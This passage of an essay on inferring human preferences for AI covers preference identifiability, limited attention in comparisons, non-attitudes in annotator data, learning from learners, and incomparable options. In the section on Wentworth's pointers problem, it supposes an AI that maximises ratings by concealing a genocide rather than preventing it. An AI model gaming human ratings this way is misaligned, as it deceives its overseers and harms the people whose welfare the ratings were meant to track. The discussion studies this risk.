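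Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, but their conclusion depends little on it. Even if a short rule could extract the true preferences from behaviour, the true explanation would be about as simple as the empty one, so simplicity would still be no reason to prefer it. A more technical objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. But choosing that language would require already knowing the answer. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't remove the problem either.

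The observer therefore needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observation alone cannot establish. An assistant might assume that people with time to read three job offers rarely choose the one they like least, which would rule out the reversed explanation. It might also assume that a choice people say they regret was probably a mistake. People constantly make judgments like these about each other and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions.

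Information about how a person reaches decisions could help too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and call because his confidence suggests that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's behaviour, the money explanation would be much more plausible. But the observer would first have to know which processes in Alice's brain represent the cards, which also requires interpretation.

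I think the result shows that some assumptions are unavoidable, not that inference is hopeless. The practical question is how wrong the assumptions can be before the conclusions become useless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas psychologists find that people give extra weight to the immediate present. Suppose the job-seeker keeps planning to enrol next month and keeps putting it off. A standard method might infer that they don't want the qualification, while a method that allowed for present bias might infer that they want it quite a lot.

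Skalse and Abate don't expect any behavioural model to be entirely right outside very narrow settings. They cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. Psychological research can therefore improve the estimates, though they will still depend on assumptions.

### Differences that people overlook

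Asking people to compare two options may seem safer than watching them make plans, but they can judge only the differences they notice. Xing's model of comparisons takes this into account:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

The rewards are those the person would give after considering everything relevant. *Attention* is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. The *default* covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as which option appears first.

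Suppose the job-seeker chooses A over B 60% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.4. The difference in reward could be 0.4 with attention of 1, or 4 with attention of 0.1. With attention of 1 and a default of 1.4 in A's favour, B could even be better by 1. Xing proves that choice percentages alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because for any rewards and levels of attention there are defaults that reproduce the data exactly. If all the defaults are zero, the percentages show which option in each pair is better, but not by how much.

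Low attention also makes each answer less informative. Suppose an interviewer knows the size of the difference between two offers but not which is better, and wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. If attention multiplied by the difference is 0.4, Xing's formula gives a minimum of 21 answers. If attention is ten times lower, the minimum is about 2,000. Helping the job-seeker notice the important differences could therefore be more useful than repeating the same question many times.

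When attention varies between pairs, the log-odds may not add up, and then no set of scores fits all the answers. Xing gives an exact test: scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as from A to B, B to C and back to A. Xing's example has true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, no defaults, and a small positive number ε:

| Comparison | Difference in reward | Attention | Log-odds |
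|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

Around the cycle, the sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. The Bradley–Terry method finds a compromise. If all pairs come up equally often and C's score is zero, then for small ε the scores *a* and *b* must satisfy two equations, which match each option's total log-odds to the data:

(*a* − *b*) + *a* = ε + ε

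(*b* − *a*) + *b* = −ε + 5ε

The solution is *a* = 8/3 ε and *b* = 10/3 ε. B gets the higher score even though A is better and wins both of its comparisons. When ε is about 0.4, the log-odds correspond to choice shares of 60%, 60% and 88%, as in the three job offers that were ranked incorrectly.

Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are right. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the scores are the true rewards on a different scale. But suppose job-seekers also favour well-known firms for reasons they would reject on reflection, and each firm's fame gives it a fixed boost. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, so the test is passed even though the scores include the boost.

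Xing used this test and found that the cyclic share of the variation in Chatbot Arena votes was slightly larger than sampling noise would explain. The analysis excluded ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The excess remained significant when Xing changed the minimum to 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. After allowing for sampling noise, the information lost by using a single set of scores falls to about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

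If limited attention caused the cycles, they should be more common where answers are harder to judge. The cyclic share was highest for coding questions, at 8.1% compared with 4.5% expected by chance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). For creative writing it was 4.1%, with 2.9% expected, and for mathematics it did not exceed chance. Xing considers the ordering suggestive. The mathematics result fits the theory less well, since an error in a proof can be as hard to spot as an error in a program.

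### Response times and gaze

How long people take to choose may reveal how strongly they prefer an option, which the choice alone does not. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains why with a model from psychology in which a person decides once enough evidence has built up. A strong preference makes the evidence build up faster, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in reward. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites earlier work in which combining response times with choices made learning substantially more data-efficient. It also proposes a training method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned reward.

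Xing used data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew which bar was closer and by how much. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about this difference, including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about its size, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about its size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference affected the most sensitive person's choices about six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's.

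This shows that response times can measure something that choices miss, but not that they can distinguish a small difference between options from a hidden one. Evidence might build up slowly because two job offers are almost equally good or because the adverts leave out what makes one better, and the job-seeker could take equally long in both cases. Judging angles is also a much simpler task than choosing a job.

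Gaze might be more useful for this purpose. In the same experiment, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the bar itself. It is unclear whether looking longer affects the choice, because people may look longer at something they have already started to favour. Still, gaze records could show what people never considered. If the job-seeker splits evenly between two offers without opening either page about the team, the assistant shouldn't conclude that the two teams are equally appealing.

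### Inferring values from other values

A person's behaviour can never reveal everything they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem* in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in the bedroom, but would certainly prefer not to have one there. Spotify can predict what music someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but that approach needs precedents, which don't exist for new technologies or new kinds of disaster.

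De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are more predictable than they look because many of them serve other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can also infer that she wants to avoid flu.

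De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value to a person as the value they place on it for its own sake, plus the value it has because it changes the chances of other things they care about. Suppose Miriam would pay $500 to avoid flu and thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 30% to 10%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 20% of $500, or $100, to her. If she learned that she was already immune, its value would fall to zero.

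According to de Font-Reaulx, researchers have neglected this structure because a utility function can represent that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. A system using inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. This is the same mistake as attributing the classroom reward to someone who only wants job B, and it would lead to similarly bad advice if the vaccine stopped working.

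The criticism applies more to some reward models than to others. A score for each outcome leaves out the reasons, but a reward function combined with a model of what leads to what can represent them, and de Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. It is still difficult to choose the right reward. His proposal helps by adding the plausible assumption that people usually value courses and vaccines for what they lead to. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. De Font-Reaulx supports it with evidence from neuroscience that the brain calculates expected value, but someone still has to decide which values are basic. The job-seeker, for example, might value friendship at work for its own sake or as a way to enjoy the day.

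The method also depends on knowing what people believe. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies in a shop, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An assistant that knows he hates anchovies has more reason to suspect a mistake, and could reasonably point it out. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a harder case, in which someone wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. An observer might know both that they want a cigarette and that they would refuse it if they knew the risks. Better inference would make the observer more certain of both facts, but it would not determine which one an assistant should act on.

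## What if people do not know what they want?

A good model of how people turn preferences into choices is no help if the person had no preference to begin with. The job-seeker will probably answer any question the assistant asks, but the answer could come about in several ways:

- They have no preference. The assistant asks whether interview invitations should begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and they pick one to be polite.
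- They form a preference while answering. They have never weighed a pension against a shorter commute, and the wording of the question affects which seems more important.
- They have a preference but are still discovering it. Someone who has only worked in offices may not know that they would be happier outdoors.
- They have a preference about something they cannot observe, such as whether a firm treats its cleaners in another country well.

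The assistant learns nothing from a polite answer about "Hi" and "Hello". It can learn from the other answers, but it would be wrong to treat them as measurements of a settled preference.

### Answers without opinions

People sometimes answer survey questions without having an opinion. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in different years. On several issues, the correlation was so low that many people might as well have answered at random. Converse concluded that they had no opinion on these issues. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

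People whose answers change may still have an opinion. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

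Ignoring ties, at least two explanations fit the 68% exactly. People may have had a fixed preference in 36% of the comparisons and chosen at random in the other 64%, where their answers would match by luck half the time (36% + 32% = 68%). Or they may have had a favourite in every comparison and picked it 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Non-attitudes are very common under the first explanation and absent under the second. Asking a third time would not distinguish them, because all three answers would match in 52% of comparisons under either explanation. With a fourth round, all four answers would match in 44% of comparisons under the first and 41% under the second. Researchers also have to consider whether the question gives anyone a reason to care.

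### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who do care about the options but have not yet decided how to rank them. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. Simon et al. (2008) repeat other researchers' comparison of this process to architecture rather than archaeology.

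Much of the evidence comes from *preference reversals*, in which two methods that should rank options identically rank them in opposite orders. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, give choosing and pricing as examples. Suppose a safe lottery ticket has a 90% chance of paying $10, and a long shot has a 20% chance of paying $50. Someone asked which ticket they would rather have might pick the safe one. But when asked how much money would be exactly as good as each ticket, the same person might say $8 for the safe ticket and $11 for the long shot.

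These answers contradict each other. If the long shot is as good as $11 and the safe ticket is as good as $8, the long shot must be better, but the person chose the safe ticket. No utility function can produce both the prices and the choice. If the person is willing to trade on these answers, a dealer could sell them the long shot for $11, swap it for the safe ticket, and buy that back for $8. The person would again have no tickets and be $3 poorer.

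One plausible explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prizes, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. An assistant that learned from choices would recommend the safe ticket, and one that learned from prices would recommend the long shot. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of measuring them rank the same options differently.

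People may have stable preferences about some choices. For example, someone would presumably choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 20% chance, and would also put a higher price on it. An assistant could trust rankings that stay the same when the method of asking changes, and be cautious about the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. They want developers to distinguish this person from someone who has no preference at all or whose answers change with the wording or order of the options.

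### Looking for inconsistency in feedback data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for these problems in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots about subjects of their choice. The participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was.

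Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of nearly equivalent items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people lack a preference. A robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gave a rate of 55%, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers draw the pairs. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues think one request is more harmful than the other. In one of those four, the first request asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about them. The average rating rose from 28 to 51, which looks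 more like careful reading than inconsistency.

The other three pairs are a better test because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that they differed only in wording. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. They could have judged each request by whichever words stood out. But they may not have realised that the two requests were equivalent, in which case they lacked knowledge of reactors rather than a view about harm.

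For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same reply from the same chatbot. They classified each case by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
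| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so the score may depend on which quality the person has in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues found that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes. This result is less informative than it sounds, because they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about them.

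They also selected these cases for their large gaps, so the table cannot show how common such gaps are. Kirk and colleagues had looked at every case they could find where someone rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean of 35.4 when different people rated the same reply. However, most of the repeat ratings arose because two chatbots gave the same reply to one message. People could probably see both copies at once, which makes consistent ratings much easier.

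### What a consistency filter removes

A developer might respond by discarding the least consistent annotators. To study the effect of this on PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same size from all that person's ratings

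A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means their ratings varied as much within the theme as they did overall, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than people with ratios above it. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If the two groups are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

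The other main result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering annotators by consistency changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed 11. Together that makes 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6% figure, although the paper does not explain it. Verdicts also flip more easily in PluriHarms than they would in most datasets, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled it with borderline requests, aiming to take 64% of them from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

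A more serious problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer twice. Suppose Rosa and Tom each rate five requests about self-harm and five about privacy, and both sets range from innocent to dangerous. Rosa reacts only to the topic and gives every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 10, so her ratio is 0. Tom reads each request closely and gives the five in each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. His ratio is slightly above 1, no better than random, so the filter would remove him and keep Rosa, even if he would give exactly the same scores next week.

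This is a realistic worry because Li and colleagues built the dataset from requests that varied in harmfulness. It might also explain part of the 13-point gap, since someone who rates nearly everything about a serious topic as harmful tends to have both a low ratio and a high average.

There is some evidence that these ratings partly reflect something stable and specific to each person. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when given the group's average ratings instead. This does not show that the least consistent annotators have stable views. A simple way to find out would be to check whether a model can predict their remaining ratings equally well.

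Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so filtering probably would not exclude a particular demographic group. But the people it removed were more permissive about harm, so it would still exclude a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

Their proposal to repeat some questions in a later session seems much safer than filtering by this ratio, and it would not penalise Tom. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. But even someone whose repeated answers differ may have real views that depend on context. The person who gave the Kanye West reply both 87 and 54 might give steady answers to separate questions about whether it was balanced and whether it was useful. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend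 splitting questions this way, which would keep information that deleting the scores would lose.

Repeating a question also cannot reveal whether people understand it differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could answer consistently each time they are asked.

### Watching someone learn

People also make inconsistent choices while they are finding out what they like. Someone might watch comedies, documentaries and westerns before discovering that they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer could infer from this process. In the paper's model, each action has a fixed reward that the learner discovers through experience. The observer sees the learner's actions but not the rewards.

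Suppose the job-seeker does temporary work and chooses an office or a warehouse each week. Their *regret* is the total reward they would have got by always choosing the better option, minus the total they did get. If an office week is worth 1 and a warehouse week is worth 0, trying the warehouse ten times gives them a regret of 10. If they never go back to the warehouse, their average regret is 0.1 per week over 100 weeks and 0.01 per week over 1,000 weeks. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time.

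An observer can do nearly as well as such a learner by always predicting that the learner's last action was the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most the learner's regret plus 1. In the example, an assistant that recommended whatever the job-seeker did the week before would lose at most 11 points over 100 weeks. A similar result holds when the best action depends on the situation, with at most one extra point of loss for each situation.

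Finding the best action does not reveal how much better it is. Suppose the job-seeker chooses the office every week. At least two sets of rewards would make this perfectly sensible:

| | Office | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The two are equally good | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The office is much better | 1 | 0 |

The job-seeker has no regret and behaves identically in both cases, so the observer cannot tell which row is right. The distance between the rows is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so any guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 100 weeks the total error could be at least 35, and it would keep growing in proportion to time. The difference matters if, say, new travel costs reduce the value of office work by 0.2, because the warehouse is then better under the first row while the office is still better under the second.

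This is a worst case, and some learners reveal more by trying both options. But low regret alone does not guarantee it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more about a *Boltzmann learner*, whose choices are noisy in the same way as in the Bradley–Terry model but depend on current estimates of the rewards. A number β, which multiplies the difference between the estimates, sets how closely choices follow them. The estimates improve, so that their total error grows more slowly than time. If β is 1 and the estimates have become accurate, the observer can now tell apart someone who finds the two jobs equally good, who will choose the office 50% of the time, and someone with rewards of 1 and 0, who will choose it 73% of the time.

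The method with a proven guarantee calculates which rewards would produce the observed share of past choices for each action. With high probability, the total error in the rewards grows more slowly than time, so the average error tends to zero. This holds for a single repeated decision, and also for decisions across many situations if errors count for less in situations the learner rarely visits. The observer must know β and, as with Bradley–Terry scores, fix the overall level of the rewards. The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it is weak if the learner chooses some actions very rarely.

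For the Boltzmann learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some method can match the choice probabilities implied by the true rewards, with a total error that grows roughly with the square root of time. They show that such a method would also limit the total loss from acting on the observer's predictions. For a single repeated decision, the proved result already gives a rougher limit. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the best action.

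All these results are more useful for films than for careers, because most people will not try enough jobs for long-run guarantees to matter. Even the Boltzmann model assumes that people's estimates eventually become accurate, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise may be unrealistic. They also do not establish how much an observer could gain by influencing what the learner tries. If a job-seeker has never worked outdoors, a week's trial of outdoor work might be more informative than years of records from office jobs.

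### Valuing what nobody can see

Someone can have a settled preference and still be unable to tell which option satisfies it. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of these worlds contains a genocide that the pictures do not show. The person ranks that world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the world without it. They could not correct the mistake by looking harder at the pictures.

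An AI that maximised ratings like these might conceal a genocide instead of preventing it. Suppose the person gives 100 to any world that looks peaceful and 0 to any world where news reports show mass graves. If preventing the genocide would make the world 1 point worse in some visible way, prevention would score 99 and concealment would score 100.

Wentworth argues that this problem would arise even for someone who reasoned perfectly. People care about *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a smiling colleague is really happy. They have to act on their estimates of these things, but they want the colleague to be happy, not just seem happy. Their choices also reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of people they can never affect.

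People could rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results, but they would then have to predict the consequences of each action, which may be harder still. For example, a medieval farmer could not have evaluated a plan that involved genetic engineering, because the farmer had no concept that corresponded to it.

Alternatively, the AI could use its own knowledge to work out which world the person would prefer if they knew the facts. This requires matching the things the person cares about to things that exist, a task Wentworth calls the pointers problem. It seems manageable for trees, which form a pattern that even an alien would find useful for making predictions. It is much harder for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. They want real ghosts with real feelings, so convincing them that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the preference. The AI will be wrong about ghosts if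 it adopts the person's view of the world, but under a more accurate view, the preference doesn't refer to anything.

Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. Most of what matters to a job-seeker is probably real, like trees, rather than imaginary, like ghosts. If the job-seeker wants a firm that treats its cleaners well, a job assistant can look up wages, injuries and court cases instead of asking which advert sounds kinder. It would still have to decide whether "its cleaners" includes those who work for a contractor. The job-seeker may never have thought about contractors, and the wording of the assistant's question could shape the answer.

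## What if some options cannot be ranked?

The job-seeker may understand two offers perfectly well and still prefer neither. Suppose offer A pays more and offer B would mean working with close friends. If the job-seeker says "I can't choose", there are at least three possible reasons:

- They are *indifferent*, because the offers are exactly as good as each other.
- They are *ignorant* of their own ranking. One offer is better by their own standards, but they haven't worked out which.
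- The offers are *incomparable*. Neither is better, and they are not equally good either.

An assistant should record a tie only in the first case. In the second, it should help the job-seeker think, and in the third, the options have no ranking for it to find.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the employer behind A adds $500 to the salary, making an improved offer, A+. The job-seeker prefers A+ to A. If A and B were exactly equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But $500 might not settle the choice, and if it doesn't, the job-seeker was not indifferent between A and B. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies this test to an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. A chance to contribute slightly more to the fight would not have settled the student's choice.

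The test doesn't rule out ignorance. If the job-seeker thinks one offer may be better by as much as $10,000 a year but doesn't know which, another $500 won't remove the doubt.

The test can also go wrong when people cannot detect small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes someone with a single utility function who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the utilities are 10 for A, 10.9 for B and 11.5 for A+. This person prefers A+ to A but cannot separate B from either, so the test suggests incomparability even though one function ranks all three. An improvement of more than twice the threshold rules out this explanation, so it helps to repeat the test with a larger improvement.

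| Reason for not choosing | Does a small improvement settle it? | Would knowing more settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | No |
| Ignorance | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Incomparability | No | No |

Wang points out that incomparability holds between options, not between values. Money and friendship are very different, but the job-seeker would easily choose a job with wonderful colleagues over a lonely one that paid $10 more.

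### Utility theory without completeness

Incomparable options violate completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Both men had doubts about this axiom. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without it and showed that a single utility function can still agree with every preference a person has. But that function also ranks pairs the person cannot rank, so we can't tell from its numbers which rankings are the person's own.

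The economist Efe Ok, in 2002, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok, in 2004, avoided this by using a set of utility functions. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, gives the definition of such a *multi-utility representation*:

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set

The person prefers x to y if every function scores x at least as high as y and at least one scores x higher. They are indifferent if every function gives x and y the same score. If one function scores x higher and another scores y higher, the options are incomparable.

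Suppose two functions represent the job-seeker's preferences. The first puts more weight on pay and the second puts more weight on friendship.

| Offer | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A+ | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A+ beats A on both functions, so the job-seeker prefers it. Neither A nor A+ beats B on both, so B is incomparable to each of them. But the average puts A+ above B, which is a preference the job-seeker doesn't have. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any single score implies some preference the job-seeker lacks. If the first function gets more than half the weight, A ranks above B, and if it gets less than half, B ranks above A.

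Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's version covers gambles. In the earlier example, the interviewer described a gamble between offer A (100 points) and a third offer, C (no points), and asked what chance of getting A would make the gamble exactly as good as B. Someone with incomplete preferences may have no exact answer. They might prefer the gamble when the chance of A is above 80%, prefer B when it is below 60%, and be unable to rank the two in between. The set then contains functions that give B anything from 60 to 80 points.

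More answers would not eliminate this range, even though it looks like sampling error. They would locate its ends more precisely without bringing them together, so a perfect estimate of B's utility would still be a range. A system that receives such a range also needs a rule for acting when the functions within it rank the options differently.

### Chang on parity and commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects what she calls the trichotomy assumption, that one of two options must be better or the two must be equal. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she thinks that options can also be *on a par*, as when each of two job candidates is better in some respects and worse in others. Chang regards options on a par as comparable, with parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

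Chang also argues that people can choose rationally between such options by committing to one, because the commitment itself gives them a new reason in its favour. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, illustrates this with someone choosing between philosophy and law. Once they commit to philosophy, they have more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, although they didn't before.

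If Chang is right, no evidence from before the commitment could show which career was better for this person, because neither was. Such a commitment resembles a constructed preference, but it is deliberate, while people usually construct preferences without noticing. An assistant that sees only the final choice could not tell whether the person had made a commitment or constructed a preference.

Chang's proposal for AI follows from this account. A hiring system would rank candidates where it could and flag the hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values mattered most, and its decision would change how the system treated later candidates. Chang's team is also prototyping an app that helps people identify hard choices in their own lives and make commitments. The Oxford Faculty of Law describes the work as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models, so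 it is too early to say how well the approach works.

The system would first have to recognise a hard choice, and Wang argues that current methods cannot. Some combine all the objectives into one score, which assumes that all options can be ranked. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but two options can both be on that list even if the person finds them equally good or clearly prefers one. In Wang's example, neither preventing the Holocaust nor having a piece of cake beats the other on every objective, because the cake is better on one objective and preventing the Holocaust is better on others.

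Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Suppose the job assistant's models put between 40% and 60% of the weight on the first function in the table. Some then rank A above B and others rank B above A, and the same is true of A+ and B. All the models rank A above B only once A has improved by more than 0.4 on both functions.

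This passes the small-improvement test, but someone has to choose the range of weights. With a range of 30% to 70%, A would have to improve by more than 0.8. Also, two offers with different strengths cannot get equal scores from all of these models, so the system would flag the choice as hard even if the job-seeker regarded the offers as exactly equal. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and does not test it.

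Flagging hard choices also works better when people have time to discuss them. A hiring committee can meet next week, but a self-driving car has to choose its path many times a minute, too often for its passengers to discuss each trade-off between safety and speed. Wang doubts that the car could resolve such choices in Chang's way, because no known technology lets an AI system revise its own objectives as people do. The car could pick at random. Random choice seems fine for deciding between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but much less so for a choice like the student's.

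### Is it only uncertainty?

Some philosophers think that options seem incomparable only because we don't know how they compare. On this view, called *epistemicism*, either one of the job-seeker's offers is better or they are exactly equal, and the choice feels hard only because the job-seeker doesn't know which. This would explain why small improvements don't settle hard choices, and it would let decision theorists keep completeness. It would also mean that the job assistant has a definite target.

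Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and does not try to refute it. He replies that Sartre's student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. So ignorance of the consequences doesn't fully explain why the choice is hard. But an epistemicist can say that the student still doesn't know how much each consequence matters. The example doesn't rule that out, because it covers only his knowledge of what would happen.

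Some experimental evidence suggests that practice makes choosing easier. Dhar (1997) found that people's tendency to put off a choice depended on how different the options were in attractiveness. This effect was significantly smaller when people had first practised trading the options off against money. Epistemicists could say that practice helped people discover their exchange rates, but it may instead have led them to adopt rates they didn't have before.

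Whether an assistant should ask more questions depends on which view is right. More questions could reveal the answer if the job-seeker does not know how the offers rank, but if the offers are incomparable, further questioning may only push the job-seeker into constructing an answer. Rephrasing the questions would not fully distinguish the two cases, because an answer the job-seeker has constructed and committed to could be as stable as a ranking that already existed.

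### The money-pump objection

Another objection is that people with incomplete preferences can trade themselves into a worse position. Suppose the job-seeker holds offer A+. They have no preference between A+ and B, so they might swap A+ for B. They also have no preference between B and A, so they might then swap B for A. Both swaps seem permissible, but the job-seeker ends up with A, which is A+ with $500 less pay.

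This differs from the usual money pump, which relies on circular preferences. Someone who prefers each option to the previous one has a reason to make every trade, even though the trades lead back to the start. The job-seeker has no reason to make either swap, but the objection is that their preferences don't rule out either one.

The standard reply is to add a rule against accepting any option worse than one you have already given up. After giving up A+ for B, the job-seeker must refuse A. They can follow this rule without deciding whether A+ is better than B. Critics dislike that the rule makes choices depend on the past, since someone who was offered B first and never had A+ could still swap B for A. This seems a minor drawback, and an assistant could easily keep a list of the offers its user had turned down.

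Even if the reply failed, the objection would show only that incomplete preferences are risky, and people could still have them. An assistant that fills the gaps in the job-seeker's preferences to protect them from bad trades is changing those preferences rather than estimating them.

### What forced choices look like

In most preference data, people have to choose one of two options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a choice can make a rational person look error-prone. They model someone with two utility functions who, when forced to choose between incomparable options, gives the first function a weight *w* and the second a weight 1 − *w*. The person has no settled view about the right weight, so *w* varies randomly around an average *t* from one question to the next.

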